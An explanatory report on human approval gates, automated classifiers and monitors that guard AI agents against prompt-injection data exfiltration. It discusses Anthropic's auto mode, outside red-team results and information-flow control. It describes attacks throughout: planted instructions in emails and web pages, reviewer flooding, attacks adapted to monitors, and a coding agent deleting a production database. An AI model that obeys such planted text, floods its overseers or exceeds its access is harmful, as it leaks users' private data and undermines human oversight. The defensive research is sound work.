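A person or program other than the agent has to write the statement of consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and never reads the agent's account of it. When the agent creates a file, the monitor marks the file as derived from all the input material, even if the agent used only part of it. The monitor then compares each proposed action with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

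In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and classified two as unknown. It detected 95% of the violations visible in the action itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. The cases were scripted variations on 24 templates, so they vary less than 240 separately written cases would.

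The researchers also let the monitor block violations and unknowns with no person involved. For an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the share of attacked runs in which an unsafe action went through fell from 43.3% (52 of 120) to 5.0% (6 of 120). For a second small model, Qwen3-8B, it fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

If cases the monitor marks as unknown count as blocked, it would have stopped 94% of the violations in the first test and about 6% of the harmless actions. The volunteers with the best display denied 76% of dangerous requests and 14% of harmless ones. The volunteers and the monitor judged different cases, but the gap raises the question of why a person should decide at all when the monitor is sure. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the unknown cases, with a note on what evidence is missing.

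The monitor has weaknesses that a person could help with. It needs a complete record of the agent's actions. With part of the record removed, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every unknown cut the share of harmless runs completed to 77%. Against attacks adapted to the monitor, it detected 75% of such violations.

It also relies heavily on the user's instructions. Without them, it detected 38% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and its false alerts tripled. Hossain's scenarios included explicit restrictions, such as sending an auditor "summary totals only". Dana asked only for a summary of her inbox, so someone would have to turn that request into a rule that the assistant may read her mail but send nothing. Most users won't think to write one.

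### When the request is accurate and the reviewer is wrong

Even with the best display, people approved nearly one in four dangerous requests, and they would probably approve more at work, where attacks are rare.

Binding can't correct this kind of mistake. Suppose the gateway shows Dana the payroll file and the stranger's full address, and she mistakes the address for her accountant's new one. When she clicks allow, the gateway makes sure that exactly this file goes to that address. Weng leaves for future research the question of whether people understand an accurate request. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that runs an action only if a single-use permission covers it exactly. No unauthorised action got past the system in 400 coding tasks, but Santos-Grueiro points out that properly authorised work can still be wrong.

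Repeated requests weaken the protection too. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded the reviewer with requests always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited. With limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each request was another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake.

Binding also does not stop actions that never reach a reviewer. The 3% of attacks that got past the careful simulated reviewer used only actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

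## When to ask for approval, and what vendors and regulators advise

An approval gate can hold every action, only the risky ones, or just the plan the agent proposes at the start. Asking for approval more often shows the reviewer a larger share of attempted leaks, but it also tires her.

### Every action, risky actions or a plan

If every action needs approval, no leak can bypass the reviewer, but the requests pile up quickly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a developer who asks Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code may get dozens of approval requests from that one task.

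Most of those requests aren't worth the time it takes to read them. As before, a leak costs $1,000 and the developer's time costs $60 an hour. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the reviewer catches 60% of attacks, reading a request prevents an average loss of $0.60 (0.001 × 0.6 × $1,000), which pays for 36 seconds of reading. For a type of action where only one request in 100,000 is an attack, the prevented loss pays for about a third of a second, so it's better not to show the developer the request at all.

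Limiting approval requests to risky actions works only if the software correctly identifies which actions are risky. Many products classify actions by how much they change things, so reading is treated as safe and deleting as dangerous. This is a poor test for exfiltration, because a web request that changes nothing can send private data out in its URL.

A better test is whether the action would send private data to an outside party. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a safeguard meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI calls these cases rare, so users should see few confirmation requests.

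Asking for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. In Yan's experiment, when a model screened out the plainly necessary actions, reviewers blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who reviewed everything.

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions. But Dana would approve the plan "read the inbox and write a summary" before her assistant had opened the stranger's email, so her approval would help only if the software then held the assistant to the plan and blocked any email that wasn't in it. That is easy for a summary but harder for a task like "answer my suppliers", where the agent has to read the mail to find out whom to write to.

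If Dana is asked for approval just before the email goes out, she sees the final recipient, text and attachment, which reflect any planted instruction the agent has followed. She also gets more interruptions. An email assistant could reduce these by saving its drafts and showing them together at the end of the task, but this doesn't work for web requests, because the agent needs their results to continue.

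### Checkpoints that save time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked how the timing of checks could save users time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents, and seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result. People who found a mistake at the end usually went back through the steps to find where it started, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the rest. One common mistake was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one travel booking, the agent logged a start date of 4 July but selected 9 July.

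The researchers built a model that chooses when to interrupt. For each possible next checkpoint, it estimates

expected time = C + P₀ × T + Σ Pₘ × (D + F + R + Tₘ)

where

- C is the time the user needs to check the work so far;
- P₀ is the chance that the agent has made no error since the last check, and T is the expected time for the rest of the task in that case;
- Pₘ is the chance that the first error came at step m;
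- D, F and R are the times to find that error, explain the fix and redo the work;
- Tₘ is the expected time for what remains after that.

The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total. It schedules more frequent checks when the agent is unreliable or when redoing the work would take a long time.

In a test, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made a mistake in each of these tasks. One extra task had no mistake, which kept people from always expecting one.

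Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with the final check. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to look through. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

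This is good evidence that people don't mind a few well-placed interruptions, but little evidence about theft. Six of the seven tasks contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look for one. The checkpoints also came after the steps they covered, which is fine for a shopping basket but too late for a sent email, because a leak can't be undone. And because the model accounts only for time, it would give a very reliable agent almost no checks, even if the agent's one failure in 1,000 steps sent out the payroll file.

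Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real failures can do much more harm than wasting time. They suggest that future systems add mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For an agent that handles private data, sending anything to a new recipient would be an obvious place for one.

### When the agent has to remember to ask

Dana's email gate holds every outgoing message, whether or not the assistant judges that it needs approval. Developers of browsing agents often instruct the model itself to stop and request approval before certain actions, because these agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and ordinary software can't easily distinguish a click that sends a message from one that opens a menu.

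OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the Operator browsing agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks in 20 categories. It also reports that confirmations cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. That is almost the same as the rate at which the agent asked, so OpenAI seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If users caught 60%, as Yan's participants did, the reduction would be about 55%.

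The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) are higher, at 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. OpenAI doesn't define the score, but 1.00 presumably means that the model asked every time it should have. Neither card describes planted instructions in these confirmation tests. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction as part of its job might be less likely to ask for confirmation before following it.

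OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a more useful measure because it counts bad outcomes instead of requests. OpenAI tested its models on computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each model worked with and without a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval. The table shows how often some of the bad outcomes occurred.

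| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented about 80% of the unauthorised transactions by Sol, the older model, but only 38% of its exfiltration. It made no real difference to exfiltration by Astra. In a purchase, the checkout is an obvious point at which to ask for approval. An agent that pastes a customer's details into the wrong channel probably treats it as ordinary work, so it doesn't apply the rule about asking before disclosures.

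These tasks tested carelessness more than resistance to attack, and OpenAI doesn't present them as prompt injection tests. Still, using the better model reduced leaks more than adding the policy did. Astra without the policy leaked data about half as often as Sol with it.

### What the published guidance asks for

Other organisations advise companies that build agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is part of Amazon's design guide for its cloud customers. *Tools* (2026) is part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of risks for AI applications and agents.

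Google described its browser's defences in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), and Microsoft described its defences in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025).

| Guidance | When to ask a person | Role of approval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Before any change, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages | A main control on risky actions |
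| Model Context Protocol | Before sensitive operations, with a person always able to deny a tool call | A main safeguard, but only recommended |
| OpenAI | Before consequential actions, or when private data would go to a third party | A backstop behind the model's training |
| Google | Before visits to sensitive sites, sign-ins with saved passwords, purchases and messages | One of several layers |
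| Microsoft | Before some actions that an injected instruction could trigger | A backstop, alongside blocks on known leak routes |
| OWASP | Before high-risk actions | One of several mitigations |

AWS advises against sending every action to a person for approval, because it "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and the research on habituation and rare targets supports that. It also advises using fixed rules to decide how risky an action is, instead of a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent. An instruction planted in that text could cause the model to mark a leak as low-risk. If nobody answers a request in time, the action should normally stay blocked.

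Other parts of the AWS guidance fit the evidence less well. It lets read-only operations run without approval, so an agent could still send data out in a web address unless the rules treat outside requests separately. It requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes, so a coding agent might need permission for each file it edits. It also recommends showing reviewers the agent's chain of reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences. The sources and consequences should help, but the reasoning comes from an agent that may have been tricked. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, showing the agent's explanation undid the benefit of an accurate request.

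AWS rightly advises that each allow rule cover one specific command, type of argument or resource, and that the riskiest actions either have no allow rule or need fresh confirmation from time to time. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in current products tend to widen with every "always allow" click, and that the products have no systematic way to narrow them again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which they attribute to settings that gave the agent too much access.

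*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. It also recommends distinguishing between denying one action and rejecting a whole approach. If Dana denies the payroll email, she presumably doesn't want the assistant to upload the file somewhere instead.

To prevent exfiltration, MCP's specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues tentatively supports this. The specification uses "MUST" for some safeguards, such as checking a tool's inputs, but only "SHOULD" for always having a person who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, so a product can follow the standard without ever asking anyone for approval.

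Under one of the stricter rules, software that uses MCP must not trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless the tool comes from a trusted server. This matters for approval because, without the rule, a gate that skipped approval for any tool labelled "read-only" would let the tool's supplier decide what the reviewer sees.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all put other defences ahead of human approval, and reviewers' measured catch rates support that choice. Google's account of Chrome doesn't include how often the agent asks for approval when it should. OpenAI also has a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, which pauses ChatGPT's agent if the user leaves the tab. This ensures that the page is open while the agent works, but people who watched an agent in the study by Tang and colleagues often looked only where the agent went.

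OWASP recommends human approval for high-risk actions, but its 2025 list of risks for agents includes "human-agent trust exploitation". The recommendation is consistent with this, because a reviewer who trusts the agent too much can still stop some attacks.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike this guidance, European law makes human oversight compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

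Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The article would normally cover an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, but not Dana's inbox assistant.

The Act originally applied these rules to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products. Companies should check the Official Journal for the dates in force before planning.

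Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an "allow" button alone is not enough. A company whose reviewers approved 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would struggle to show that its oversight was effective. But the article sets no minimum catch rate and requires no test, so a company can document its oversight without measuring how well it works.

The part on automation bias is weaker still. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training can't prevent the bias, so making reviewers aware of it probably won't change many decisions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers help only if they rely on different evidence, which the signers at Bybit did not.

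### Planted test requests

Airports measure whether baggage screeners are paying attention with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. An approval gate could test its reviewers the same way by occasionally showing them fake requests to send private data to a stranger, which it would never carry out.

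*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that managers need to combine results from many images before judging one screener, and that the images need to represent the real range of threats. The first finding suggests caution in judging a single developer from fake requests. A developer who gets 100 requests a day, with one fake in every 200, would face about ten fakes a month. If she caught five of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. A team of 50 such developers would see 500 fakes a month, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four or five percentage points, though the margin could be somewhat wider because the same people answer repeatedly.

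The tests might also improve the catch rate. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of getting people to find more rare targets. Most failed, but after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback, people kept finding more of the rare ones.

Fake requests work partly by making reviewers more suspicious, so they also lead reviewers to deny more harmless requests. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 10% of attacks when they make up one request in 10,000. If one request in 200 were a convincing fake, and she minded missing a fake as much as missing a real leak, she would catch about 75% of attacks but deny 9% of harmless requests, up from 0.05%. At $10 per false alarm, that adds about $9,000 of lost work for every real attack. The extra catches would prevent $650 of damage per attack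 if a leak costs $1,000, or $65,000 if it costs $100,000.

Testing a sample of staff for a few weeks a year would cost much less and still show whether the gate works. Reviewers would need to know that tests occur, and the gate should reveal each test as soon as they answer. Otherwise, someone who denies a real attack may assume it was a test and fail to report it.

No agent product appears to offer a way to test its human reviewers. Wang and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in 21 agent systems, and none of the five involves testing the reviewer. The closest example is Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, so the software for such tests exists, at least in a research version. A vendor could offer it to customers who want to know how well their reviewers perform.

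## Automated reviewers and fixed limits on outbound data

Anthropic hired its testers to compare human reviewers with a model that could replace them. The model is part of auto mode, an automated reviewer that decides whether Claude Code's actions may run. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it began doing the same in most of its Claude apps. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs with no user present still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

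### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug, and the agent fetches a web page containing an instruction to upload the project's access keys to a stranger's server. Before the page reaches the agent, a probe scans it for text meant to redirect the agent. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place, so the agent may still propose the upload.

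Claude Code then compares the upload with any permission rules written by the developer or the company. A deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule sends it to a person. Most allow rules still apply, but auto mode drops those broad enough to let any code run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, most file reads and edits inside the project need no further check. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate model.

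The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, so the planted instruction can't reach it directly. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because a misled agent might argue that the upload is fine. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the material the agent had read, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

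The instruction file is a possible weak point because anyone who can change the project can change what the classifier reads. Teams that use auto mode should review edits to that file as carefully as edits to the code.

The classifier's decision on an outbound action depends heavily on the destination. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it. Administrators can add their own domains, storage and services. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, auto mode also checks whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine work in one repository and a leak in another.

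A user can override most blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" counts as permission to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Exfiltration is in a stricter category that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve. A developer who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

An absolute prohibition on exfiltration still works only if the classifier recognises the leak. An administrator can also easily remove the built-in rule by accident, because a new list of absolute prohibitions replaces the defaults unless it includes the marker that keeps them.

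When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. These requests should get more attention than routine ones because, like a browser's malware warning, they appear only after something has looked suspicious.

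### What a person adds to the classifier

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, each tester faced one dangerous command. Testers denied 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers denied 6 that the classifier had allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

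| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Human review adds little to the classifier partly because testers tended to miss the same commands. They denied 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have denied about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, instead of 6. Presumably some commands looked harmless, so both missed them. Anthropic hasn't said how many different commands it used, so one or two deceptive ones could account for much of the overlap.

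The result need not hold for better-designed requests. If c is the share of the classifier's misses that a person denies, the share stopped by either is

0.890 + 0.110 × c

In the experiment, c was 0.05. The testers saw the text of a command and had to work out what it would do. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the fullest display denied 76% of dangerous requests. A reviewer who did that well on the classifier's misses would raise the total to 97%, but that figure is optimistic because those misses are probably harder than average and half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were dangerous.

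In practice, nobody knows in advance which actions the classifier has missed. To find them, a person would have to review everything it allowed, including the many harmless requests that auto mode was meant to spare them.

One way to shorten that list would be to send people only the doubtful cases. The classifier's two stages make it possible to estimate how well this would work. The first stage answers quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. Anthropic's launch figures show the effect of each stage.

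| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The doubtful cases would be those that the first stage flags and the second clears. By these figures, they include 3.9% of the exfiltration attempts and 8.1% of the harmless actions, so a doubtful case is about half as likely to be an attack as an average action. If one action in 10,000 were an attack, a person reviewing the doubtful cases would find one attack in roughly 21,000 requests. The attacks in this estimate are synthetic and the harmless actions come from Anthropic's staff, but the figures would have to be very wrong for this review to be worth a person's time.

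People could help more where the classifier can't tell what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Claude Code could prompt the user with "Did you mean to let the agent overwrite the branch's history?", and the answer would settle the matter. Such prompts would be rare, and the user is better placed than any model to answer them.

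False alarms are less disruptive with auto mode than with a human reviewer, since the agent usually finds another way to do the job. But they may affect more sessions than the 0.4% rate suggests. Gusto, a payroll software company, has had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of at least one block, so almost all of Gusto's blocks could be false alarms.

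Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose the mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

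Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic studied while making the changes, so the held-out results are better evidence. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures. But the rate for everyday mistakes may not be lower. At launch, the classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, compared with 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* also describes a monitoring tool that the company is building for coding agents.

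Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the product's automated reviewer |
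|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero reflects the Claude models' own resistance more than it reflects auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most two attacks left to stop. Codex's results are more informative about automated reviewers, because its reviewer had many attacks to stop and cut the number that succeeded by about 70%.

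The comparison between the two companies' products is less certain. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks in advance against an older Claude model, and they didn't adapt to the models under test. Attackers who can adapt do much better. Gray Swan's automated attacker, for example, got 18% of its coding attacks on Opus 5 past Anthropic's probes.

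On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

### Approved destinations and network isolation

Some limits work even if no human or model recognises the attack. If the software lets an agent connect only to a short list of approved destinations, a leak to any other address fails, however convincing the planted instruction was. In the formula for the chance of a leak, this raises b, the chance that a later barrier stops an action that got past the gate. Network isolation cuts off all outside connections.

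In Claude Code's auto mode, a developer can say "don't push", and the classifier will block pushes because it rereads the conversation before each decision. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and if it drops that message, the prohibition is lost. A deny rule is a fixed limit that stays in force because ordinary software applies it before the classifier is involved.

Fixed rules fail when they describe the action too narrowly. Anthropic notes that an ask rule for pushes matches the start of the command, so the same push written another way doesn't trigger it. A limit on network connections is more robust because it applies regardless of which command opened the connection.

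Approving a destination can also allow more than it seems to. A network rule that permits a code-hosting site permits uploads to any of its millions of accounts, including an attacker's. Dana's assistant has the same problem because every email leaves through the same mail server, so a useful limit for her would have to apply to recipients.

Someone also has to choose the list, and agents often need a site that nobody thought of. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no network access by default. The agent names the sites that a command needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and the sandbox then allows access to only those sites for that one command. The classifier may approve a bad site, but a program that the command starts can't contact a site the agent didn't name.

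Willison has explored a design in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and only the code it runs goes inside. This limits how much of the user's machine a mistake or a planted instruction in that code can reach.

### Tracking where data came from

A list of approved destinations applies the same rule to all data, but Dana's accountant should receive the payroll file and not her private letters, and a customer should receive neither. Information-flow control can make these distinctions by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as an agent uses it.

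Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If Dana and her accountant may read the payroll file, and Dana and her lawyer may read a contract, then the readers of a summary of both are

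{Dana, accountant} ∩ {Dana, lawyer} = {Dana}

An outbound action can run without a request if it satisfies either of two rules:

- *Trusted action:* only trusted data has influenced the decision to take the action.
- *Permitted flow:* every recipient is allowed to read the data.

Once Dana's assistant has read the stranger's email, anything it decides is untrusted, so the payroll email breaks the first rule. It also breaks the second, because the stranger isn't allowed to read the file. The software stops the email and asks Dana, without needing a model to notice the planted paragraph. Sending the same file to her accountant satisfies the second rule and doesn't need her approval.

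The first rule would be very restrictive if one untrusted email affected everything that followed. Some systems therefore hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work. That model refers to each email by a variable whose contents it can't see, and a second model reads and summarises the contents in isolation. If the agent only has to summarise an inbox, the planning model may never need to see the contents.

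Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, an earlier system of this kind. Prudentia's planning model takes the rules into account, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted content once. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approval requests.

The researchers counted requests on tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, averaged over five runs.

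| Design | Requests, over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules added | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Untrusted text hidden as well (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Planning model aware of the rules (Prudentia) | about 17 | 59.1% |

The first two designs completed the same share of tasks, even though the labels removed a third of the requests. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 requests compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

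On WASP, a set of 84 website tests with planted instructions, Prudentia made no requests for human approval and no attack succeeded. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of the tests, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks were simple, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the agent could do them without reading untrusted content. A task like answering suppliers' messages would be much harder, because the agent would have to read them.

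People must still decide on the remaining requests. Kolluri and colleagues say that no attacks succeed in their AgentDojo setting, but they assume that a person stops every dangerous request, which people in experiments don't do. The guarantee covers only actions that run without a request. An endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because one careless approval can allow ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private data because the decision to release it depends too much on the situation.

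The labels also have to be correct. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 production systems they examined let users label data this way, which they attribute to a mismatch with how people think about their files. A mail program could supply some labels, since it already records who received each message. When nobody was available to approve exceptions, earlier systems with fixed rules completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks.

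In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) consider such label systems too rigid. Their system instead learns what is normal for an agent from its past runs. It checks the pattern of actions and where each argument came from, then compares sensitive values with a fixed list, and uses a model only for cases still undecided. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. It is more flexible than label systems but offers no guarantee, and it relies on the agent to report where its arguments came from, which a misled agent could get wrong.

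### Whether a model should decide

Wang and colleagues argue that models can't replace people, and two of their reasons would still apply if models became far more capable. First, a request like "fix this bug" leaves out facts about what the user would accept, and no model can recover missing information. Second, a model that guards another model is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, so the protection is circular.

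They also argued from industry practice that, by their count, none of the 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent as of April 2026. That argument is much weaker today. Auto mode, then a month-old preview, has become the default for one of the most widely used coding agents, and Codex also has an automated reviewer.

The point about missing information is stronger, but it supports asking the user only when something is missing. Dana asked for a summary, which is already enough to rule out sending the payroll file. People also don't always consult their own intentions when asked. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Wang and colleagues accept that current approval requests work badly and want models to filter out the clear cases, so they now disagree with Anthropic mainly about who should decide the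 unclear ones.

The circularity objection applies only partly to auto mode. Its classifier never receives the text that misled the agent, but it still has to judge commands that the misled agent wrote.

Willison objects to any defence that works only most of the time. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), written when auto mode launched, he said he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict files and network connections.

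Human reviewers are unpredictable too, and by Anthropic's figures they are much less reliable than automated ones. In August, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

His objection is stronger for attacks than for accidents. An overeager agent isn't trying to get past the classifier, so even one that misses 17% of overeager actions, as Anthropic's did at launch, stops most of them. An attacker can test variations in private until one works, then use it on many people, because their classifiers are all much the same, whereas human reviewers differ from one another. If unapproved destinations are blocked, an attacker gains nothing by trying the same one again.

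Fixed limits are therefore worth their inconvenience where a leak would be serious and the legitimate recipients are few. Dana's firm sends its payroll file to an accountant and perhaps a tax office. If the mail software refused to send it anywhere else, neither Dana nor a classifier would have to recognise the stranger's address. Dana would only have to approve new recipients, which might happen once a year, and she could phone the accountant before agreeing.
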